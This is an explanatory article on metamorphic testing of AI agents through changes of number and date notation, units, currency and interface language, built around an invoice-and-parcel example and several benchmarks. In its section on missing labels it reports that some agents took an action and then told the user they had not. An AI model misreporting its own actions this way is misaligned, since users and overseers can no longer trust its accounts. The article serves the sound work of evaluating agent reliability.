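# Locale, unit and format changes as tests of AI agents

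## Locales, notation and metamorphic testing

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools or operating software over several steps. For example, it might read an invoice, look up the supplier and enter a payment. Much of what it reads follows regional conventions. A German supplier writes one thousand two hundred and fifty euros as 1.250,00 €, while an Irish one writes €1,250.00. Locale tests take such a task, change its language, number or date notation, units or currency, and check whether the agent still completes it correctly.

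Such tests draw on software engineers' long experience with locales, the regional settings that control how programs display and read data. They also draw on metamorphic testing, a method dating from 1998 for judging a program by comparing related runs.

### What a locale controls

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Locale Data Markup Language (LDML)* (2026), a standard for exchanging regional data between systems, treats a locale as an identifier for a set of preferences many users share. The identifier is a short code, such as en-US for American English, en-GB for British English or es-419 for Latin American Spanish. The preferences include rules for writing and reading dates, times, numbers and currencies, as well as measurement units, sorting order and translated names for countries, languages and time zones. Users can override individual preferences, so someone with American settings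 may still use metric units or dates in the form 2002.03.15.

Operating systems often separate these settings. The Open Group's (2004) specification for Unix-like systems has separate categories for numbers, money, dates and times, sorting, and system messages, so one machine can show English messages alongside German number formats. A tester can therefore change one setting and keep the rest fixed. The separation also makes an agent's task harder, because the agent can't reliably infer the number format from the language of a menu.

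Most locale settings affect only appearance, but sorting order can change results. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a query for customers whose names fall between "Abbot, Cosmo" and "Arnold, James", which returns different lists on two systems with different sorting rules.

A locale determines how an amount of money appears, including the symbol and separators, but not which currency a customer owes. Switching a computer from French to American settings does not turn a euro invoice into a dollar invoice. A test that changes the currency therefore has to change the task's data, and so does a test that gives a parcel's weight in pounds.

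Localisation is the broader activity of adapting a system to a market. W3C's *Language Tags and Locale Identifiers for the World Wide Web* (2026), a draft from the consortium that sets web standards, defines it as tailoring a system to the cultural expectations of a target group, and includes translation as one part of that work.

### Value and notation

With a two-decimal format, a spreadsheet cell that stores the number 1234.5 displays 1.234,50 under German settings and 1,234.50 under American settings. Microsoft's *Display dates, times, currency, fractions, or percentages*, a help page for Excel on the Mac, explains that a number format changes how the cell looks but not the number it stores. The thousands separator comes from the operating system's regional settings. Calculations use the stored number, so doubling the cell gives the same quantity under both settings.

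The value is the quantity, date or amount itself, and the notation is how it appears in writing. (Even "1234.5" in the paragraph above is a notation, since print has no other way to show a value. Inside the machine the number has no separators at all.)

A display can also drop information. Microsoft notes that Excel may show a rounded figure while it calculates with the full one. A cell that holds 22.95 but is formatted without decimals displays 23, so anyone who copies the figure off the screen loses the decimals.

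The standard remedy for this confusion in software design, which the Unicode Consortium describes as best practice, is to store and exchange data in a language-neutral form and format it only when a person needs to see it. W3C calls such a form "locale-neutral" and gives the ISO 8601 date formats as an example. In the most familiar of them, 4 March 2026 is written as 2026-03-04.

An ordinary program that reads the stored cell gets the value directly, but an agent often has to work out the value from the notation in a scanned invoice, a screenshot or an email. It then has to pass the value on in a form the next tool accepts. Many tools take their inputs as JSON, a text format for data in which a number may contain a decimal point but never a comma. An agent that reads 1.250,00 must therefore send 1250.00, and nothing in the software checks that it has converted the number correctly.

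### Comparing two runs

Testing a program ordinarily requires knowing the right answer. Testers call the source of right answers an oracle, and many programs have no practical oracle. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced a way to test programs without one and illustrated it with a program that finds the shortest path through a network.

Suppose the program reports that the shortest distance from x to y is 34. In a large network, checking that figure is about as hard as computing it. But if every link runs in both directions, the shortest distance from y to x must also be 34, so the tester swaps start and end and runs the program again. A different distance proves a fault, even though nobody knows the true distance. The route may differ between runs, because two routes can tie for shortest. The rule fails in a network with one-way links, so the tester has to know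 whether the network has any.

Chen and colleagues also saw value in passing tests, which testers usually set aside as uninformative. Their 1998 report shows how a passing test can suggest further tests that reveal a fault. In its example, a faulty program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 for 25 and correctly returns position 6. Searching for the neighbouring items, 18 and 40, exposes the fault. The program finds neither, because an error in one line makes it skip an element whenever it moves into the upper half of the list. Similarly, an agent that has correctly paid an invoice for 1,250.00 may still fail when the amount is written in another format.

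The rule that links the runs is a metamorphic relation: it states how the correct result should change, or not change, when the input changes in a known way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication, which for two inputs reads:

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the system under test, x₁ the original input and x₂ the altered one. If the relation R_in holds between the inputs, the relation R_out must hold between the outputs. In the network example, R_in is "x₂ is x₁ with start and end swapped" and R_out is "the distances are equal". For an agent, the source run is the run on the original task, and the follow-up run is the run on the changed version. Invariance relations require the same outcome in both runs, while conversion relations require a known change, such as kilograms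 to pounds.

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes metamorphic testing in four steps. The tester picks a source input, transforms it, runs the system on both versions and checks whether the two outputs are related as expected. No one has to label the right answer, so the tester can repeat the procedure on as many inputs as the budget allows.

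Researchers were slow to apply metamorphic testing to natural-language systems. Cho and colleagues searched the literature from 1998 to mid-2024 for papers that did so, excluding those only about bias, and the earliest of the 44 they kept dates from 2018. Zheng and colleagues place the turning point for large language models at the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, with the steepest growth after 2024.

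In one metamorphic test on text, Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether one sentence followed from another, and the model replied that it neither followed nor conflicted. After they paraphrased the input, the model replied that it did follow. The two replies can't both be right, so the test flags the pair without identifying which one is wrong.

A flagged pair is not always a fault. Across some 560,000 tests on three models, an average of 18% broke the relation, but when the team checked 937 of these violations by hand, only about 60% were real faults. Most of the false alarms came from a long-standing limit of the method: it is hard to guarantee that a rewrite in natural language asks exactly the same thing. Changes of notation should produce fewer false alarms. Once the convention is fixed, 1,250.00 and 1.250,00 are equal by rule, so nobody has to judge whether the meaning has shifted.

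The opposite weakness, passing a wrong answer, is harder to avoid. Zheng and colleagues point out that in tests of factual accuracy, a model that repeats the same false statement under every wording satisfies the relation and passes. An agent that wrongly pays 125 euros in both runs would pass for the same reason. Where the right answer to the source task is known, it makes sense to check the source run against it before comparing the two runs.

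### From wording to end states

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, applied the method to seven language models and 19 multi-step problems from fields such as physics, economics and statistics. They prepared eight versions of every problem. One was the unchanged text, a control for the random variation between a model's replies. Six reworded it: a paraphrase, a reordering of the facts, a longer version, a shorter version, an academic framing and a business framing. The eighth added a contrast with some other scenario or a common misconception, and de Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge that this version does not strictly preserve the meaning.

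The researchers scored each reply by converting it and a reference solution into vectors, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and measuring how closely the vectors' directions matched. A response counted as stable if a rewrite changed this score by less than 0.05. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was stable on 79.6% of responses, and the least stable, gpt-oss-20b, on 27.0%. Larger models were not always more stable, since the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B reached 69.7%. The version with the added contrast lowered the average score of all seven models.

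A stable response can still be wrong. Hermes-4-70B came closest to the reference solutions, with an average score of 0.667, but was stable on only 50.7% of responses, while the most stable model averaged 0.514. Some of the change between versions is probably chance, because each model attempted each version only once, with settings that allow random variation.

The study varied wording and framing but not locale. Its measure would also work poorly in a locale test, because a score for overall similarity may barely distinguish a reply that ends in 1.25 euros from an almost identical one that ends in 1,250 euros.

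*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) extends metamorphic testing to agents, judging them by what they have done in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping tasks. Two task descriptions form a pair if they should lead to the same end state, meaning what the agent leaves behind in files, databases and accounts. The agent may take different steps in the two runs and word its closing message differently. In the travel tasks, for instance, the checking program looks up the reservation and checks that its status is "confirmed" and that the passenger's name is correct.

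Gupta's list of alterations includes date format changes and swaps between a calendar date and a word like "tomorrow". The experiments applied date changes in the same batch as synonyms and reordered constraints, so there is no separate figure for dates.

Tests of agents often do have an answer key. In the travel check, for example, the tester set up the task and knows which booking should exist. The follow-up run still helps to locate the cause of a failure. If an agent succeeds in the source run and fails in a follow-up run where only the date notation differs, the notation is the obvious explanation. The difference could also be due to chance, so scoring has to use repeated runs of both versions.

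### The invoice example

For example, an agent has to process an invoice for 1,250 euros, due on 4 March 2026, and send a 22.95 kg parcel by courier. It must approve invoices under 2,000 euros, schedule payment for the due date, and book the parcel if it weighs less than the courier's limit of 23 kg. After a correct source run, the accounting system contains an approved invoice and a payment of 1,250 euros scheduled for 4 March 2026, and the courier's system contains a booking for 22.95 kg. These records are the end state, which does not include any message from the agent saying that everything went well.

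Five changes to this task each produce a follow-up run:

| Change | Source run | Follow-up run |
|---|---|---|
| Number notation | €1,250.00 and 22.95 kg | 1.250,00 € and 22,95 kg |
| Date notation | 4 March 2026 | 04/03/2026, day first |
| Unit | 22.95 kg | 50.60 lb |
| Currency | 1,250.00 euros | 1,375.00 US dollars, at a rate of 1.10 dollars per euro given in the task |
| Interface language | English, with a button marked "Approve" | German, with a button marked "Genehmigen" |

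Each follow-up run changes one row and keeps the others. The figures are chosen so that a misreading can go through without causing a software error. An agent that reads 1.250,00 as one and a quarter finds a total far below the approval limit and pays 1.25 euros. An agent that swaps day and month gets 3 April, which is a valid date but makes the payment a month late. The parcel clears its limit by 50 grams, so rounding to the nearest kilogram can remove the margin.

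## When the outcome should stay the same, convert or change

Changing the format of an invoice amount from 1,250.00 to 1.250,00 should not change the payment. Billing the same debt in dollars should convert the payment at an exchange rate the tester knows. If the invoice names no currency, the agent may have to ask the user which one applies before paying anything. The tester has to decide which outcome is correct before the follow-up run, because almost any difference is easy to excuse afterwards.

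### Invariance and conversion

Let v stand for the values in a task, such as an amount, a due date and a weight. Let r be a way of writing them, and F(r(v)) the end state the agent leaves after reading them in that form. Before comparing two end states, the tester puts both into canonical form, one agreed notation for all results. Call that step C. For a second notation r′, the invariance relation is

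C(F(r′(v))) = C(F(r(v)))

and the conversion relation is

C(F(r′(v))) = g(C(F(r(v))))

where g is a map the tester fixes in advance, such as multiplying by 2.20462 to get from kilograms to pounds. Invariance is the special case in which g changes nothing.

In the invoice example, changing only the number notation must not change the payment, its date or the courier booking. Suppose the user also wants a one-line shipping report, in kilograms in the first run and in pounds in the second. The report should give 22.95 and then 50.60, while the payment stays at 1,250 euros. One pair of runs can therefore contain both relations, so g has to multiply the figure in the report and leave every other field unchanged.

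A change of currency also converts one part of the end state and leaves another the same. If the invoice is billed as 1,375 dollars, the payment converts but the approval stays the same, since the debt is still worth less than the 2,000 euro limit. A careless agent that compares 1,375 directly with 2,000 also approves the invoice, so the tester needs a limit between the invoice's value in euros and 1,375 to expose the mistake. With a limit of 1,300 euros, the correct decision is still to approve, but the careless agent refuses.

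Whether a test expects a converted result or an unchanged one depends on the canonical form the scorer uses to compare answers. *FinRetrieval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that look up financial data, has a scorer that accepts "13.359 million" where the answer key has "13,359 thousand". A scorer like this would treat a parcel's weight in pounds and the same weight in kilograms as one result, which turns the conversion relation into an invariance relation. That works if the user only wants to know how heavy the parcel is. But if the user asked for pounds, an answer in kilograms would wrongly pass, so the scorer should check the unit before it normalises the figure.

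### Comparing end states instead of text

Gupta defines an action metamorphic relation for agents as a pair (φ, ψ), where φ rewrites the task description and ψ is the expected relation between the end states of the original and rewritten tasks. Usually ψ is the identity, so both tasks should lead to the same result.

One of Gupta's scheduling tasks asks for a meeting about "Review" on 2026-01-01 at 09:00, and the correct end state is a calendar with that single entry. If a follow-up run writes the date as 1 January 2026, the same entry is still correct. Comparing the agents' replies could be misleading, because "Booked for New Year's Day" and "Meeting scheduled: 2026-01-01" may both be true despite their different wording, and two confirmations may be identical even if one of the calendars is empty.

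In practice, Gupta runs the same checking program on both end states and requires the same verdict. This is weaker than requiring equal end states, because the program checks only the fields it names. For example, one travel task asks the agent to book Bob the cheapest flight from London to Paris, but an agent that booked both available flights would also pass.

*WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) checks for such side effects. Its agents edit spreadsheets, documents, calendars and messages, and a run succeeds only if it produces the required results and leaves every other file that existed at the start byte-for-byte unchanged. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the required results in 59.3% of tasks but met both conditions in only 49.2%. A locale test that compared only the payment field would miss an agent that paid correctly but also reformatted every amount in the ledger.

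Gupta's figures, from only 20 tasks, show that rewriting a task can affect how often an agent succeeds. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs on the original descriptions and 88.1% on the more heavily altered ones. Changing date formats was only one of several alterations behind the drop.

### The argument for the tests

The case for treating a changed outcome as a fault runs as follows:

1. Both versions of the task contain the same values.
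2. Each version states the convention in force, or the agent can recover it from material within reach.
3. The correct action depends only on the values and the convention.
4. So if the outcome differs by anything other than the expected conversion, the agent has made a mistake in at least one of the runs.

*Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026), a study of systems that process documents with language models, rests on a similar principle, that changing a document's format should not change the substance of the output. The conclusion does not establish the cause of the mistake, which may be chance.

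A tester can accidentally break the assumption that the values are equal. If the tester rounds the parcel's 50.60 lb to 51 lb, the follow-up parcel weighs 23.13 kg and exceeds the courier's 23 kg limit, so an agent is right to refuse to book it. Dates can shift too, because "tomorrow" matches a calendar date only if the agent's clock shows the day before.

### Missing labels

Suppose the tester deletes "EUR" from the invoice, leaving a bare 1,250.00. The convention may still be recoverable. If the supplier's record gives euros as its billing currency and the last ten payments went out in euros, the agent has good reason to pay 1,250 euros, and the invariance relation survives. If the supplier bills in several currencies and nothing in the files says which one applies, there is no correct payment to compare with. (A missing label is not the only gap of this kind: without a known number convention,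 1.234 may be a little over one or more than a thousand.)

Language models often guess at missing information without telling the user. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about Indian mutual funds. Three models gave 7 wrong answers out of 126 when they received every candidate figure with a clear label, and 96 out of 126 when they received a single vaguely named figure that was not the quantity in question. One question was about net inflow, the money investors put into a category of funds minus what they took out. The data contained only a field called "growth", which held the change in total assets. GPT-4.1 reported it as the net inflow, and the figure was 2.9 times too high. In a larger set of 162 answers based on vague data, the models asked the user a question once.

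The comparison doesn't isolate the label, because the vague records also lacked the right figure. In a further test on three small models, Yadav and colleagues kept the single wrong figure but gave its field an accurate name. Mislabelled answers fell from 42 to 10 out of 54 when the figure belonged to something clearly different, such as another company, but only from 59 to 57 out of 72 when it was closely related to what the user wanted. Even when a number is accurately labelled, an agent may still treat it as the one the user asked for. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was wrong on 38 of the 126 questions with vague data. On the rest, it mostly pointed out the gap or asked for clarification.

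An agent doesn't need to ask about every gap. Yadav and colleagues call a gap material if filling it differently would change the answer by more than the reporting tolerance. A parcel marked 22.95 with no unit weighs either 22.95 kg or, if the figure is in pounds, 10.41 kg. Both are under the courier's limit, so the parcel can be sent in either case, but the weight on the booking would differ. If the invoice shows only 1,250.00, with no currency, it is under the approval limit in both dollars and euros, but the payments would differ by about 114 euros.

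For material gaps, the same researchers recommend that the assistant first use what it knows about the user. Failing that, it should say which reading it has used and name the alternatives. It should ask only if it has no basis for an answer, and decline if the data cannot supply one. This order suits questions better than payments, because a reader can choose between two labelled figures, while an agent making a payment has to settle on one amount. The agent should ask earlier when an action is hard to reverse.

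*AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, separates agents that ask and wait from those that ask but go ahead without an answer, and agents that flag an assumption from those that treat it as fact. Flagging the assumption is enough for the shipping report. For the payment, the agent has to ask and wait, because the correct end state is that no money has been sent.

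Deleting a label therefore changes the expected behavior from acting to asking. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks on this pattern. One version of each task is complete, and the other has a single change that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail, an ambiguous request or a failed tool. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts in the first version and asks or refuses in the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

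Averaged over 17 models, agents acted correctly in 80.6% of the complete tasks and held back correctly in 59.1% of the altered ones. The best model got 59.5% of pairs right. Of the benchmark's eight categories, missing details and ambiguous actions are the most similar to missing labels. Scores on pairs ranged from 34.2% to 69.4% for missing details and from 19.2% to 53.3% for ambiguous actions. Solving the complete version of a pair did not make a given model more likely to hold back in the altered version. Newer models have replaced most of those in the study, so the figures are better evidence that acting and holding back are separate skills than of current performance. In 2.6% of the altered tasks, the agent took the action and then told the user it had not, which is another reason to inspect the accounts as well as the message.

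An agent can also pass by guessing correctly instead of asking. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools on a user's behalf, some tasks withhold information that the agent should ask for. Of 5,311 attempts that ended without a reply from the user, 248 passed, more than half of them on three tasks. Two language models reviewed these successes. In 64 cases the agent had read evidence that favoured the right value, and in others it had applied a common default that happened to match. Similarly, an agent in a European setting could assume that an unlabelled invoice was in euros and happen to be right. A tester should therefore either make the true currency an unlikely one or check directly that the agent asked.

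Pushing an agent to ask questions can make it ask needless ones and give fewer correct answers. Yadav and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, a prompt that made it compare the data with the question before answering. On 53 items with vague data, its wrong answers fell from 38 to 9, but its questions to the user rose from 1 to 33 and its plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. It also asked a question in 21 of 53 cases where clear labels made one unnecessary. A test that removes labels therefore needs to include the labelled version too, and to count a needless question there as a failure.

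### Round numbers, cheap hotels and free text

The premise that correct action depends only on values and conventions fails when the request itself refers to the notation. A user who asks for the parcel's weight to the nearest whole number should get 23 in kilograms and 51 in pounds. But 51 lb is 23.13 kg, so the two correct reports do not match in canonical form. The tester can fix the relation by converting the exact weight before rounding. A vaguer request, such as "pay a round sum on account, roughly half", has many acceptable answers in either currency, so no single rule converts one answer into the other. The tester can then only check that each payment falls within a reasonable range.

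"Book a cheap hotel" raises a different problem, because what counts as cheap depends on the place and the traveller. If the follow-up run lists the same hotels with their prices converted into dollars, the correct choice should stay the same. But the agent might reasonably take dollar prices as a hint that the user is American and used to paying more. Stating a budget removes this ambiguity. So does asking for the cheapest hotel, because converting every price at the same rate doesn't change their order. Gupta's travel task also depends only on the order of prices. Its two flights cost 500 and 300, with no currency given, and Bob's flight is the same in any currency.

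If the agent adds a free-text note to the payment, its wording will differ between English and German, so the tester should compare only the facts in it, such as the invoice number. Notation inside the text is harder to judge. In a French task from Ranaldi and colleagues, the agent works out a mileage claim of 112 km at 0.38 euros per kilometre and emails the result to a treasurer. The check requires "42,56", so an agent that writes 42.56 fails although its arithmetic is right. In an Italian task, a reminder letter must contain "1.250,50".

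These checks are defensible, since both tasks come with files in the local notation and a letter to an Italian client should follow Italian usage. But a French treasurer could easily read 42.56, and paying the wrong sum is a much worse mistake. A scorer can record separately whether the value is right and whether the notation suits the reader. Ranaldi and colleagues count both kinds of error in one category, values written in the conventions of the wrong setting. They found such errors in 15.2% of the 400 failed runs they inspected by hand, with 6.8% in English settings and 21.4% in the others. The category includes both an American date order in an Italian calendar and a harmless decimal point, so the figures do not show how often the value itself was wrong.

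### When localisation makes a new task

Localisation can change more than notation. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) adapts 165 tasks into five languages from GAIA, an English benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools. One question is about returning bottles for a reward during a road trip. A machine translation into Korean had kept the American highways and imperial units. Reviewers replaced the highways with Korean routes, converted the units, switched to a Korean recycling scheme and changed the date to one when South Korea offered the reward.

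Only the units have a known conversion. The Korean answer can't be calculated from the English one because the new route has a different length and the new scheme pays a different amount. An agent could get the English version right and the Korean version wrong without misreading any numbers. The Korean version therefore needs its own answer key, and comparing the two runs can't show whether the change in notation affected the agent.

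Kim and colleagues argue, with good reason, that a literal translation describes an expatriate's situation, while most Korean speakers would ask about Korean roads and rewards. They also warn that a literal translation often leads the agent to translate the question back into English and solve the American task, which defeats the purpose of testing it in Korean. They keep the American setting where a country has no equivalent.

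Three models' scores rose by between 10.9 and 32.7 percentage points after the review, only partly because of localisation. The reviewers also corrected answer keys that no longer matched their questions. One key had kept the English chess move Rd5 where a German speaker would write Td5, for *Turm* (rook). In another, the Olympic country code CUB had become the Arabic for "lion cub". Correcting tasks with such mismatches changed whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer counted as right in 67.9% of cases, compared with roughly half for tasks with cultural problems. Many tasks had several problems at once, so these figures are only associations. In a locale test, though, an answer key left in the old notation will cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

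Full adaptation is the better way to measure how well an agent serves Korean users, but the wrong way to find out whether a decimal comma confuses the agent. The expatriate's situation is also normal in the invoice example, since an Irish company with a German supplier receives German invoices every month. A tester can change the notation there and leave the places, laws and prices alone without making the task artificial.

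Ranaldi and colleagues' tasks are even further from a paired test, because no task has a counterpart in another setting. They wrote 200 tasks for each of eight settings, covering seven languages. They balanced the settings by topic, application and solution length, but they caution against attributing differences in score to language alone.

### What a calculus of units proves

Computer scientists have worked out when a change of units must not affect a program's behaviour. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) extends that theory to programs that convert between units. Its calculus is a small programming language designed for proofs, in which every number has a unit and adding metres to feet is an error until the programmer converts one of them. A proof checker has verified all the paper's theorems.

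A tester who rewrites all the weights in a task from kilograms to pounds is rescaling a unit, which means multiplying every quantity stored in it by the same factor. Allen proves that if a program never converts units and never names a fixed amount of some unit, any rescaling changes its output by exactly the factor that the output's unit requires. The sum of two weights is multiplied by 2.20462, while a comparison between them gives the same result. If the tester rewrites the 22.95 kg parcel as 50.60 lb and the courier's 23 kg limit as 50.71 lb, the decision must stay the same.

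Conversion weakens the guarantee. Take a program that converts a length from metres to feet by looking up the size of each unit in a table. Double every number stored in metres, double the metre's entry in the table, and leave feet alone. The input has doubled and so has the conversion factor, so the answer is four times as large. But the answer is in feet, which did not change, and it should have stayed the same. In general, let the rescaling multiply unit u by ψ(u) and unit v by ψ(v). Converting from u to v then gives

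new result = old result × ψ(u) × ψ(u)/ψ(v)

whereas an unaffected program would give the old result times ψ(v). For any result other than zero, the two agree only when ψ(u) = ψ(v). A program with conversions is therefore safe under rescalings that multiply all units of the same kind, such as all lengths, by the same factor. Allen proves that no weaker condition will do.

Whether the agent needs the exchange rate depends on where the approval limit is given. If the limit is in the task data and the tester converts it together with the invoice, the agent can compare two dollar amounts without the rate. If the limit of 2,000 euros is in the agent's standing instructions and the invoice arrives in dollars, the agent has to convert, and its decision depends on the rate. Allen makes the same distinction for tolerances. A tolerance written into the program as a fixed amount ties the program to a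 particular scale, while one supplied as an input rescales with everything else.

Allen also uses a method for tracing conversions through a program to certify that going from metres to feet and back gives the original value whatever conversion factor the table contains, because any error cancels out. An agent that uses the same wrong factor in both directions will therefore pass a round-trip test, turning 22.95 kg into the wrong number of pounds and then back into 22.95 kg. Checking a one-way conversion against a known answer exposes the mistake.

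The theory covers only units related by multiplication. Temperature scales also have different zero points, and Allen leaves them as an open question. A tester can still convert a single reading, such as 20 °C to 68 °F, but the same calculation can give different results on the two scales. Doubling 20 °C gives 40 °C, or 104 °F, while doubling 68 °F gives 136 °F. Allen's theorems also do not guarantee how an agent will behave, because they apply to programs that have passed a check on their units, and a language model reading an invoice has not. A tester can use them to work out which relations a correct agent would have to satisfy.

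For the invoice task, the relations come out as follows:

| Type of change | What stays fixed | What converts | What voids the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number notation | Payment, approval and booked weight | The way figures appear in letters and emails to local readers | The agent has no means of telling which separator marks the decimals |
| Date notation | The day of the payment | The way the date appears in messages | The order of day and month is unknown, or "tomorrow" refers to a different day |
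| Measurement unit | The parcel's actual weight and whether the courier accepts it | Figures that the user or a form requires in the new unit | The unit label is missing, or rounding moves the parcel across the limit |
| Currency | Supplier, due date and approval under a limit of the same worth | The amount paid and recorded | The task gives no exchange rate, or the right choice depends on local prices |
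| Interface language | Payment, dates and booking | The language of notes and messages, where the reader needs it | The new language implies a different user, place or set of rules |
| Label removed | Everything that the missing label does not affect | Acting becomes asking, if the gap is material | Other records reveal the missing currency or unit, so the agent should act as before |
| Full localisation | The general kind of task | Only isolated quantities, such as a distance that both versions share | New places, prices, laws or schemes, which require a new answer key |

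## Decimal and thousands separators

A decimal separator marks where the fraction of a number begins. A thousands separator, also called a grouping separator, splits the whole part into groups to make it easier to read. English uses a point for decimals and a comma for thousands, while German reverses them. An agent that reads a number containing a point must therefore work out which convention the writer followed.

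### The main conventions

In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested language models on arithmetic in six number formats. They also sampled 500,000 documents from each of four large text collections to estimate how common each format is in training data.

| Decimal | Grouping | Example | Where it is common | Share of training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | Comma | 922,436.38 | United States, Britain, Thailand | 63.3% |
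| Comma | Point | 922.436,38 | Much of Europe and Latin America | 6.6% |
| Comma | Thin space | 922 436,38 | France | 10.2% |
| Point | Thin space | 922 436.38 | Scientific writing in English | 8.3% |
| Comma | Apostrophe | 922'436,38 | Switzerland, Liechtenstein | 2.1% |
| Point | Comma, Indian groups | 9,22,436.38 | India, Bangladesh | 9.5% |

The regional labels are approximate. Reddy and colleagues assign the format with a space separator and a decimal point to Russia and Ukraine, where a decimal comma is standard, and Swiss amounts of money usually combine the apostrophe with a point. The shares are also approximate, because the count leaves out any string that fits more than one format, such as 125.3.

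The Indian system groups the last three digits together and the digits before them in pairs. For example, 9,22,436 is nine lakh (a lakh is 100,000), twenty-two thousand, four hundred and thirty-six. Indian and Western grouping look the same for numbers below one lakh.

Some languages, including Hindi, Arabic and Persian, also have their own digits. In Hindi, for example, 1729 can be written as १७२९. Arabic also has a dedicated decimal sign, ٫, which isn't also used as a thousands separator. The same team estimates that 72.4% of the digits in training text are written as 0 to 9, 12.2% are Perso-Arabic and 9.1% are Devanagari, the script of Hindi. No other script exceeds 1.4%.

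### Which strings are ambiguous

Take a number made of digits, points and commas, and suppose the writer correctly followed either the English or the German convention. In both, the decimal separator appears at most once and no grouping separator comes after it. Exactly three digits follow each grouping separator, and the first group has one to three digits and does not start with zero. These rules eliminate one of the two readings for most strings:

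| String | Value if English | Value if German |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250.00 | 1250 | Impossible: a grouping point after the decimal comma |
| 1.250,00 | Impossible: a grouping comma after the decimal point | 1250 |
| 1.250.000 | Impossible: two decimal points | 1250000 |
| 22,95 | Impossible: a group of two digits | 22.95 |
| 0.250 | 0.25 | Impossible: the first group is zero |
| 1250.375 | 1250.375 | Impossible: a first group of four digits |
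| 1.250 | 1.25 | 1250 |
| 22,950 | 22950 | 22.95 |

Only the strings in the last two rows can be read in two ways. A string is ambiguous when it has a single separator, exactly three digits after it, and one to three digits before it that don't start with zero. A string with two different separators has only one reading, as does a string with any other number of digits after a single separator. Spaces and apostrophes don't mark decimals in any of the six formats, so 1 250 and 1'250 are unambiguous, although a poorly written program may split 1 250 into two numbers.

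An ambiguous string may still be clear in context. If the same invoice gives a weight of 22,95 kg, the comma marks decimals and 1.250 must mean 1250. This inference fails in tables that mix formats. Plausibility helps with a courier parcel listed at 22,950 kg, since no such parcel weighs almost 23 tonnes. It is less reliable for money, because prices can have three decimals. Petrol stations quote prices such as 1.759 euros a litre, and the Kuwaiti dinar divides into 1,000 fils, so 1.250 dinars is an ordinary price.

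### How large the errors are

Reading a thousands separator as a decimal one makes a number too small. With one separator, as in 1.250, the result is wrong by a factor of 1,000. The opposite mistake is to drop a decimal separator as if it only grouped digits, which multiplies the value by ten for every digit after it:

misread value = true value × 10ᵏ, where k is the number of decimal digits

So 3,5 becomes 35 and 22,95 becomes 2295.

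The amount on the example invoice, 1.250,00 €, has only one valid reading, so an agent that pays 1.25 euros has made a mistake even if nobody told it the invoice was German. If the supplier leaves off the cents and writes 1.250 €, the amount is ambiguous.

An approval limit can catch a misreading that inflates an amount, but not one that shrinks it. If the supplier writes 1250,00 € and the agent drops the comma, it reads the amount as 125,000 euros, which is over the 2,000-euro limit, and withholds the payment. The supplier gets paid late, but somebody is likely to notice. If the agent reads an invoice for 12.500,00 € as 12.50 euros, it approves an invoice that it should have withheld.

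The original invoice is under the limit whether or not the agent misreads its separators. To test whether misreading them leads to wrong approvals, a tester needs a second invoice whose true amount is above the limit.

Dropping the comma from the parcel's weight of 22,95 kg gives 2295 kg, which the courier refuses. Dropping the digits after the comma as well gives 22 kg, which the courier accepts, leaving the wrong weight on the booking.

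### What common parsers do

A parser here is software that turns text into a number. Agents use parsers whenever they write a short program to add up a column, or when they pass a figure to a tool that expects text. An agent can therefore understand 1.250,00 correctly and still get 1.25 from the parser.

The table shows how several common parsers handle four strings from the invoice task, based on their documentation and published code.

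| Parser | 1,250.00 | 1.250,00 | 1.250 | 22,95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript, parseFloat() | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 22 |
| JavaScript, Number() | Not a number | Not a number | 1.25 | Not a number |
| .NET, US settings | 1250 | Error | 1.25 | 2295 |
| .NET, German settings | Error | 1250 | 1250 | 22.95 |
| Babel, US settings | 1250 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2295 |
| pandas, default settings | Left as text | Left as text | 1.25 | Left as text |

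JavaScript's parseFloat() keeps the longest valid number at the start of the text and ignores the rest, according to MDN's reference page *parseFloat()*. It accepts a decimal point but no commas, so it turns the English-format 1,250.00 into 1. Number() is stricter and returns a "not a number" value when invalid characters follow the digits, so a program can detect the problem.

In .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, how a program reads a number depends on the computer's regional settings. Microsoft's *Double.Parse Method* explains that the standard function allows thousands separators by default and takes its symbols from the current "culture", .NET's name for a locale. The same program can read 22,95 correctly on a computer with German settings and as 2295 on one with American settings.

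A developer asked why 2,5 came out as 25 under US settings instead of 2,500. Kaplan (2007), in the Microsoft blog post *2,5 ≠ 2,500*, replied that .NET ignores the grouping separator and doesn't add missing zeros. Nearly two decades later, .NET still ignored the separator. *C#'s double.Parse accepts non-numbers* (2025), a developer's note, reports that .NET accepts even 1,0 and read the list 200,201,202 as a single number. Programmers can prevent this by switching off thousands separators.

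Babel, a Python library for regional formats, takes the locale as an explicit setting, but a wrong setting can produce a wrong result with no error message or warning. By default, Babel deletes the grouping symbol wherever it appears, so under US settings it deletes the comma from 1.250,00 and returns 1.25. An optional strict mode rejects badly grouped numbers and suggests corrections, such as 3.000 or 30,00 for 30.00 under German settings. Even strict mode accepts 1.250, because that string is well formed in both US and German conventions.

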